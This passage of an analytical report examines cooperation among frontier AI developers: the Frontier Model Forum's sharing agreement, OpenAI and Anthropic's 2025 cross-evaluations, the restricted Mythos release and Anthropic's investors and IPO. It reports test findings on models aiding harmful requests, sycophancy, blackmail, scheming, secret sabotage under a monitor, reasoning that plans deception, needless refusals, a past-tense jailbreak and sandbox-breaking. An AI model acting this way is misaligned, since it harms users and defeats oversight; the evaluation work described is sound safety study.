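The easiest promises to check were those that produced something public, such as labels on images. Securing model weights matters more to rivals and the public than labeling does, because a thief could run a stolen model without its developer's safeguards. But a company can't publish the details of its security without helping attackers, so checking this promise required a trusted inspector, which the commitments didn't provide.

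### What Forum members may tell each other

The Forum's members took 20 months to turn the general promise to share information into a written agreement. In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published in March 2025, the Forum explained that its members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining the scope and arranging legal protections. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

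- **Weaknesses:** ways around a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help), or attempts to corrupt its training data.
- **Threats:** people who try to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and the methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act autonomously.

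Only the mention of autonomy bears directly on loss of control. The Forum's public descriptions do not mention training schedules, release dates, computing budgets or safety spending. The Forum describes the agreement's scope as narrow, and antitrust law is one reason the scope is limited. A member can use the agreement to learn how attackers get past a rival's safeguards, but apparently not whether that rival is speeding up development.

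Felstead notes that very few details of the arrangement are public. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, adds that without the full agreement, outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The commenter still sees a use for a private channel, because lawyers who would not let a company publish sensitive safety research might let it share that research with rivals.

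The best evidence that members use the agreement is the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, which reports that they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for requests about biology or computer security that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. The Forum gave no numbers and no example of a company fixing a fault because of a rival's warning. It planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

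In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal protections for sharing. It also described informal briefings in which a developer tells a government agency about a new capability or early test results. Because the briefings are voluntary, a developer could leave out anything it would rather not disclose.

Companies have also reportedly used the Forum for an obvious commercial purpose, detecting adversarial distillation. In adversarial distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's stronger one without permission. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* says this could reproduce 80 to 90% of a leading model's performance with much less computing power. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were sharing methods of detecting such copying by Chinese companies, according to the article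 *Frontier Model Forum*, which credits Bloomberg. Both accounts are secondhand, so the details are uncertain.

Stopping copying could improve safety, since a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But copying also lets cheaper competitors take the leaders' customers, so all three companies would want to stop it even if it were harmless to the public. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept a loss for safety. It may also make Chinese developers more reluctant to join a wider agreement.

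### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Felstead argues that two developers working together directly can exchange more expertise and make firmer commitments than they can through the Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited version of this in June and early July 2025. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used public APIs, which let outside programmers send requests to a model. Both companies switched off some external filters that would have blocked the tests, so the results describe the models themselves, not ChatGPT or the Claude app.

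*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's main method, which was to have one AI system test another in conversation. A version of Claude trained without the usual refusals played users and made up situations, starting from 250 written prompts. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another Claude model then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging.

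GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic expected to help with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. A simple request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 also helped with some of these requests but resisted more, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally cautious. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In extreme cases, a model urged a deluded user to get help but began to encourage the delusion after a few turns. This happened most often with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.

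Other tests were more relevant to loss of control. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and secretly carry out a harmful one while another model monitors it. The Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the models' basic ability to do the tasks with Anthropic's software. They were not acutely worried about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control by any of the models.

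OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude would resist jailbreaks, avoid inventing facts, behave honestly under pressure and follow its operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. The honesty tests used 13 situations with conflicting goals, which OpenAI had built with Apollo Research, an outside safety group. In one, a model has to promise not to use a restricted tool and later finds that breaking the promise would bring a much better result. OpenAI ran each situation 100 times per model and found almost no difference overall between its own models and Anthropic's, though o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming.

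| Test | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3 about 4%, Claude Sonnet 4 under 1% |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario, modified for these two models | Anthropic | o3 9%, o4-mini 1% |
| Keeping a password secret from the user | OpenAI | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all 100% |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70% |
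| Music questions from the same kind of test | OpenAI | Sonnet 4 refused 81% and got 25% of the rest right; Opus 4 refused 62% and got 50% right |

Claude Sonnet 4 answered only about one in five of the music questions and got three-quarters of those wrong. This suggests that the Claude models had limited awareness of their own uncertainty, although OpenAI took their many refusals as a sign of such awareness. OpenAI's o3 refused far less often and gave more correct answers, but also more fabricated ones.

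Neither set of tests supports a ranking of the two companies. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of conversations. In a different Anthropic test, where Claude chose its own lines of attack 50 times per model, o3 no longer came out ahead of the Claude models. OpenAI had designed most of its honesty scenarios to expose failures in its own smaller models, so the scenarios may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

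The companies deserve credit for publishing results that did not flatter them. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini were, overall, at least as well aligned as its own models, and OpenAI reported that Claude was slightly better than o3 at putting an operator's instructions ahead of a user's. But they saw each other's results before publication. Each also knew that the other was about to publish on its models, which could have made both a little gentler, though outsiders can't tell whether it did.

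### What each company learned

OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on. The main additions were unusual scenarios OpenAI had not focused on, such as whether a model would report its operator's wrongdoing to the press. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models but did not name a fault it had discovered only because of OpenAI.

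The clearest weakness OpenAI found in Claude was the "past tense" jailbreak, which turns a harmful request into a question about history. A model that refuses to suggest effective ways to promote racism may answer when asked which ways were effective in the past. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were most vulnerable to this jailbreak, while o3 resisted it better. Anthropic may already have known about it.

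Each company also learned something about its own tests. OpenAI used an automatic grader to judge whether a jailbreak had succeeded, and the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. When staff read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one test, a landlord asked for a polite way to turn away families and disabled people. Opus 4 gave lawful criteria for choosing tenants and explained the duty to treat applicants equally, but the grader counted this as a failure. The grader misjudged every model at times, but it made more mistakes with Claude, which made the problem easier to spot.

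Each company's access to the other's models affected what it could discover. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and found that Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying, even while planning a misleading answer. But o3's reasoning tended to contain explicit plans to deceive, which makes o3 easier to monitor. Anthropic could not have made this comparison because it could not read the OpenAI models' private reasoning.

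The exchange probably did little to change the companies' next models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Both companies reported that these models improved on some of the older models' faults, but they released them in the first week of August, about a month after the testing ended. The test results became public only after the new models were on sale.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's access

*Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API on 1 August 2025, after the tests had ended but before the results were published. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using its programming tool, Claude Code, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products.

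OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. The comparisons covered programming, creative writing and answers on self-harm and child sexual abuse. OpenAI called Anthropic's decision to block its access to Claude disappointing, said its comparisons were normal industry practice and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

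Anthropic said it would continue to allow access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". According to The Decoder, Anthropic did not make clear whether OpenAI would still qualify.

The dispute followed a similar one in June, the month the tests began, when Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a programming tool, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also cited a shortage of computing power. Anthropic was evidently willing to let OpenAI look for faults in Claude while it tried to stop OpenAI from using Claude to compete.

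That distinction is sensible but hard to enforce, because Anthropic would see identical requests in both cases. A test of how Claude responds to a suicidal user can help OpenAI judge Claude's safety, and the same answers can help OpenAI improve ChatGPT. The two companies could cooperate during the dispute partly because the testing was already over, so Anthropic's decision could not interrupt it. The case does not show that joint tests would survive a dispute that began during testing.

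### The plan for a binding testing agreement

There is no public sign that OpenAI and Anthropic repeated the exchange in the following year. Anthropic had expected such joint projects to remain a small part of its testing because they took a lot of organising and required experience with unfamiliar models. It preferred to publish its tests so that anyone could run them. OpenAI thought standard software would make further exchanges easier. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that developers still did much of their safety testing themselves in November 2026.

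In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*. Both articles relied on The Information, and neither described a completed deal. At about the same time, OpenAI disclosed wider safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026).

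Under the proposed agreement, neither company would keep the data from its tests. This responds to the problem behind the 2025 dispute, because a tester that deletes Claude's answers can't later train a competing model on them. But if the companies disagree about a result, the tester may no longer have the conversations needed to settle it. An independent body could keep the records and show them to both companies only in a dispute.

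A binding contract could also stop a company from cutting off a rival's access when the findings are embarrassing. The terms of this contract are not public, so it is unclear whether it would.

### What a harder agreement would need

The conditions for cooperation that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield describe were unusually favourable here, since neither company stood to lose much if the other did not do its part. The tests took staff time and computing power, but they used models available to any paying customer and did not delay a release. If OpenAI had failed to deliver its report, Anthropic would have lost some effort and known at once. Neither company had promised to withdraw or retrain a model if the results were bad.

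An agreement to slow down lacks most of these advantages. A company might not discover for months that its rival had broken the agreement, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model such a delay can undo joint restraint. Tests of public models don't shorten the delay, because they begin after the model is on sale.

The Forum's agreement could shorten it a little. But a member that told the others about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model would also reveal roughly how advanced its work was. This gives members a reason to withhold information that is valuable for safety, so under a voluntary system they will probably share less about such capabilities than about ordinary jailbreaks.

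To check a promise to slow down, somebody would need to see models during training and know how much computing power each company was using. Developers are unlikely to give a direct competitor that much access. An embedded evaluator could look at the same evidence and tell the rival only whether the company was keeping the promise.

Companies would also need findings sooner to check that their rivals were keeping to a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs about seven weeks after the tests ended, which did little harm because the models were already on sale. With the same delay, a company that had paused would wait seven weeks to learn that its rival had never stopped.

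## Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of holding a model back alone

A developer can keep a dangerous model off the market without its rivals' agreement, and the rivals can easily see whether the model is on sale. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Within weeks, OpenAI had a model with comparable test results. OpenAI and Google later restricted the hacking abilities of their own models, though less strictly.

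### Who received the model

When Anthropic announced the access scheme, which it called *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would release them carelessly, so it wanted to give defenders a head start.

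The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Google is a rival, but a flaw in its browser can also endanger Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic has reason to help fix it. The software developer Simon Willison noticed on launch day that OpenAI was not a named partner, although he thought the restriction was justified (Willison (2026)).

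The scheme limited who could use Mythos Preview, but not Anthropic's own use of the model or its work on the next one. Mythos 5 followed in June. Rivals could see that Anthropic was holding back a product, but had no reason to think it was slowing its development of new models.

### What the restriction cost

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits are worth less than a day of its revenue at the rate it reached later in 2026. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $125 per million output tokens, about three times the $40 that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists for the November version.

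The larger cost was probably lost sales, which outsiders can't calculate. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview scored higher than any other model on several programming tasks, and programming brings in much of the company's revenue. But according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

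### How long the ability stayed scarce

Graham expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities in 6 to 18 months. But Axios reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, which it would also offer to only a few companies.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested how far the models could get in a simulated attack on a company's network. The simulation has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

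In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. OpenAI had therefore matched Anthropic's April result less than eight weeks after the announcement.

Ten attempts per model are too few to show which was better in May. If the two were equally capable, luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time. A second simulation is better evidence that Anthropic was still ahead, because the newer Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had finished it before. Neither simulation had active defenders or penalised a model for setting off alarms, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

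A model's test score also doesn't measure what ordinary customers can do with the model. The three leading developers all eventually sold models with strong hacking abilities, but added safeguards meant to block dangerous uses.

| Developer | Restricted access | Wider release | Limits on the wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview from 7 April | Claude Fable 5 in June | Safeguards block or limit risky work |
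| OpenAI | Advanced cybersecurity features of GPT-6 Astra, from its launch | GPT-6 Astra in September | Model refuses harmful requests, and further checks can stop its work |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon from 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, for paying customers | Model refuses requests for malicious code |

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of such abilities, and that as far as it knew no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 the same month. The November version, Fable 5.2, has classifiers that block high-risk requests, such as those for penetration testing (a simulated attack on a system to find its weaknesses), and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking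 behavior* (2026).

By the autumn, Anthropic was selling the public a model that, on one test, was at least as capable as one it restricted. The company tested how many of 1,829 published flaws its models could rediscover. Opus 5.5, the public model, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%. The public's access to this ability now depended on how well Opus 5.5's safeguards worked.

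Anthropic was therefore alone in having this ability for a few weeks at most, and the public could buy a version with safeguards after about two months. Access to Mythos without those safeguards was still limited to vetted organisations on 30 November, when Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to American public-sector security teams (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

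Open-weight models could end that scarcity, because users can run them without the developer's safeguards. If their hacking ability trailed the frontier by four months, the lag Epoch AI found on its general index, an open-weight model would have matched the April version of Mythos Preview around August. The British institute's April comparison can't confirm this estimate because it included only Anthropic and OpenAI models.

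### What defenders did with the time

By early June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Some participants reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July, or more than 1,000 a day, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The consulting firm Booz Allen said one analyst used the model to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months.

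These are the participants' own counts, and Anthropic has not published how many of the 129,000 flaws have been fixed. That number matters most, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic said in June that verifying, disclosing and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. It released tools to help and said many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write fixes.

Mozilla's experience with the Firefox browser is more encouraging. One of its engineers said that work with each successive Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. A better model can find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders need a new head start each time.

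### Complaints about selective access and publicity

Anthropic chose which organisations could protect themselves first. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that a private company should not make such decisions about critical infrastructure on its own. They agreed that it made sense to start with the makers of widely used software. But medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks often run on specialised software that Mythos would probably examine less well by itself. An attacker who knew that software could supply the expertise Mythos lacked. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, and access for academic researchers and specialists in these fields.

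Indian companies had a similar complaint. Project Glasswing initially had no Indian members, and the trade association Nasscom reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian firms maintain code used around the world, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic's June expansion addressed part of this criticism. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India, and brought in more from the power, water and healthcare sectors. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Its approach favours large organisations, but repairs to shared software also protect small firms that use it. These repairs do much less for a hospital that relies on its own software.

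In October, Anthropic opened applications for three levels of access to its models' advanced security abilities (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Organisations no longer needed an invitation, though Anthropic still decided who qualified. Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also gets good publicity. In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn calls the model "much-hyped" and points out that the British tests did not settle whether it threatens well-defended systems. Schneier and Lie object more specifically that Anthropic published impressive successes and reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but did not disclose how often the model raised false alarms. They add that the security company Aisle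 reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. If so, part of the ability was already available, and the restriction gained less time than it seemed to.

Anthropic had tried to make some of its claims checkable. For flaws not yet fixed, it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that will let outsiders confirm later what it had found. It also promised a public report within 90 days. The institute's results are stronger evidence of a real advance, because no earlier model had finished the network attack, but they do not include the missing rate of false alarms. Good publicity is useful in one way, because rivals are more likely to copy a restriction that makes the company behind it look responsible.

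### What OpenAI and Google withheld

OpenAI had a programme for vetted security users before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In April, OpenAI also withheld a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the public. On 10 August, it gave vetted defenders the less restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber, when many were complaining that leading models refused legitimate work (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

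The more important decision concerned GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. The company first limited Astra's advanced security features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

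OpenAI's version of Astra for other customers relied partly on the model's refusals. In the company's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, though OpenAI had other safeguards behind the refusals. The company warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, which is also a commercial disadvantage.

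Google changed its position more visibly. An executive at its cloud business had said customers shouldn't expect a separate version of Gemini for cybersecurity (Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*). TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reports that Google announced such a model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, on 21 July and reserved it for governments and trusted partners.

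Google then extended the practice to its flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. It first gave Argon to testers and vetted defenders in its Fairwind Program, who could use the model without the usual guardrails (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Google's product lead said this made the company more confident in the rollout and got the model to defenders as soon as possible (Voice of Sikkim, *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*). Thirteen days later, Google opened Argon to paying customers worldwide (Gulf News, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon AI for global developers and businesses*, 2026).

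### A new norm or a few weeks' delay

Within six months of Anthropic's announcement, all three leading developers were giving vetted defenders special access to hacking abilities they withheld from other customers. Google is the best evidence that Anthropic's example spread, since it took part in Project Glasswing and later adopted a practice it had seemed to reject. OpenAI is weaker evidence because it already had an access programme, and its own framework required stronger safeguards at the Critical level.

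Governments may also have influenced the companies. The US government suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time under an export-control directive, which gave every developer a reason to be careful about who used such models. The companies also had a commercial reason to restrict access, because security teams are valuable customers. Tolomia (2026), in *Google is launching three new AI models, including a security tool*, presented Google's restricted July model as a rival to Anthropic's. By November, restricted access had become partly a way to sell Anthropic's model, as enterprise customers could use Mythos 5.2 through the company's code-scanning product without joining the verification programme.

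The norm that spread from Anthropic's decision is to give defenders access first and then sell a version with safeguards. OpenAI and Google copied only this least demanding part. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, whereas OpenAI sold Astra with some features held back, and Google withheld Argon from most customers for less than two weeks. OpenAI went further when it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but its concern was whether the model would stay within its authorised scope.

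Even a few weeks of early access for defenders is still worthwhile if they use the time to repair widely used software. Early access helps prevent misuse because a developer can choose its customers. It gives less protection against the second danger OpenAI identified in Astra, harmful actions nobody asked for, because the model could take them during development.

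## Investors and suppliers shared by competing developers

Google gained early access to a model from Anthropic, a rival, when it joined Project Glasswing. Google was also one of Anthropic's largest investors, rented computing power to it and sold Claude to its own cloud customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have similar ties to more than one frontier developer. A company with such ties loses money if any of those developers fails badly, so it could press all of them to be careful. But it also earns more when they all buy more computing power, and the known contracts mostly reflect its interest in selling more.

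### Who owns, supplies and resells Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The listing left Amazon with 14.7% of the company and Google with 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Neither stake has voting rights. The two stakes were worth over $300 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

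Alongside Anthropic's public offering, seven chip and cloud companies agreed to buy $26 billion of its non-voting shares. Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion each, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC the rest (Technopolis News, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, 2026). The total stakes of Microsoft and Nvidia are unknown because Anthropic did not individually name most holders of less than 5%, following a rule explained in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

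| Partner | Stake in Anthropic, November 2026 | Computing power for Anthropic | Sells access to Claude | Own models and ties to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.7% | $121.3 billion committed by 2 November 2026 | Yes | Makes Gemini |
| Amazon | 14.7%, or 23.8% if it converted all its loans into shares | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes | Makes Nova; agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI |
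| Microsoft | Share of the $26 billion purchase; total unknown | About $31 billion, October 2026 | Yes | Makes its own models; owned about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025 |
| Nvidia | $10 billion of new shares; total unknown | Chips, mostly through cloud companies | No | Makes Nemotron; agreed in February 2026 to invest $30 billion in OpenAI |
| SpaceX | None disclosed | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Through Cursor | Makes Grok |

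Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the figure for Google comes from an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus and had risen by almost $7 billion in a week. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives the terms for Amazon and SpaceX. The Microsoft figure is from the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

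SpaceX supplies computing capacity to Anthropic even though its Grok models compete directly with Claude. Anthropic expects to have all of the capacity in December and will then pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, more than half of what Anthropic earned per month in the third quarter. SpaceX therefore has a reason to want Anthropic to do well, but it could also do Anthropic a lot of damage in a dispute.

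Anthropic also depends on its partners for customers. In 2025, 47% of its revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds (24 Chasa, *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, citing Reuters). Microsoft's Azure is a third sales channel (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). Anthropic warns investors that cloud companies could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing power (summarised in NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

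The staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, described this kind of dependence in a January 2025 report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained shares, rights to some of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted on or to control certain decisions. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services.

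The staff warned that such deals could make it expensive for a developer to change suppliers, limit other companies' access to chips and engineers, and give cloud companies sensitive information about a developer's technology and plans. They did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. Anthropic has since spread its purchases across more suppliers, which makes it less dependent on any one of them but also means more of the industry profits when Anthropic grows.

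### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic devotes 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risks. The company warns that it may be unable to train competitive models without enough computing power, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

Anthropic's recent results suggest that its revenue depends heavily on new models. Revenue grew by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by only 47% in the third, to $17 billion. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. Astra came out only in September, the last month of the quarter, so it can't explain much of the slowdown.

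He also reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. In the November amendment, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach a related threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the level at which AI dramatically speeds up AI progress. Rijo explains that reaching this threshold would trigger extra safety rules.

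Investors learn much less about how long a safety delay might last or what it would cost. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will judge correctly whether a model is safe enough to release, and that other developers may not match its precautions. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will pace development only if the rest of the industry does too. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

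Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a passage saying that Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or escape the company's controls. Anthropic also warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

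Anthropic also warns investors in its IPO filing of a risk that all frontier developers share: a serious incident at any one of them could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Companies can be sued if such filings mislead investors, but they also have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so the warnings do not show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

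### How a listing could change the cost of restraint

The share sale gives Anthropic more money to survive a delay. The company expected about $79.4 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from its chip and cloud partners. It already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These sums total about $237 billion, more than three times the $69.8 billion in purchases and leases that the company must pay for within 12 months.

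Anthropic's longer-term commitments make restraint more expensive. They total $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, and National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* adds $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under contracts without fixed amounts. An earlier count based on the October prospectus was $518 billion. According to 24 Chasa, about 80% of that was for commitments that Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay for regardless of use.

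Anthropic would owe SpaceX about $9.3 billion for three months of chips at the full rate, even if it left them idle. A pause in training would waste much less than that, because Anthropic could use many of the chips to serve customers or do safety research. It would probably lose more from slower growth if its rivals released better models during the pause. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use Claude, while many of its costs are fixed. Anthropic warns that slow growth could increase the risk of default.

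Anthropic's private investors were already pressing for growth before the listing. But a daily share price lets everyone, including employees whom rivals are trying to hire, see what the market thinks a delay will cost. Restrictions on selling reduce this effect at first. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days and the co-founders up to 365, though other employees could sell up to 10% of their shares immediately.

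On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This promise goes further than the prospectus does, as Mowshowitz reads it.

Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price, even though American stock indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were evidently willing to buy shares in a company that promised restraint, but they may have doubted the promise or expected it to cost little. Their reaction to a long delay would be better evidence of whether they accept restraint.

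### What the founders and the trust control

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider more than profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors may therefore give up profit for safety, but the duty does not specify how much.

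Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance, and they could sue over too much caution as well as too little. In a listed company, owning $2 million of shares is enough to bring a case. Courts usually defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest. Anthropic's warnings should also make it harder for investors to claim that a safety delay surprised them.

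Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. On most other matters, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. Public stockholders can't outvote either group, so investors who objected to Anthropic slowing down could not simply replace the board.

Anthropic's governance structure protects a decision to slow down but does little to make one more likely. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not a safety body. A rival trying to predict Anthropic's behaviour can rule out outside stockholders overturning such a decision, but it still has to rely on the founders, who can change their minds.

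### Whether shared partners favour caution or speed

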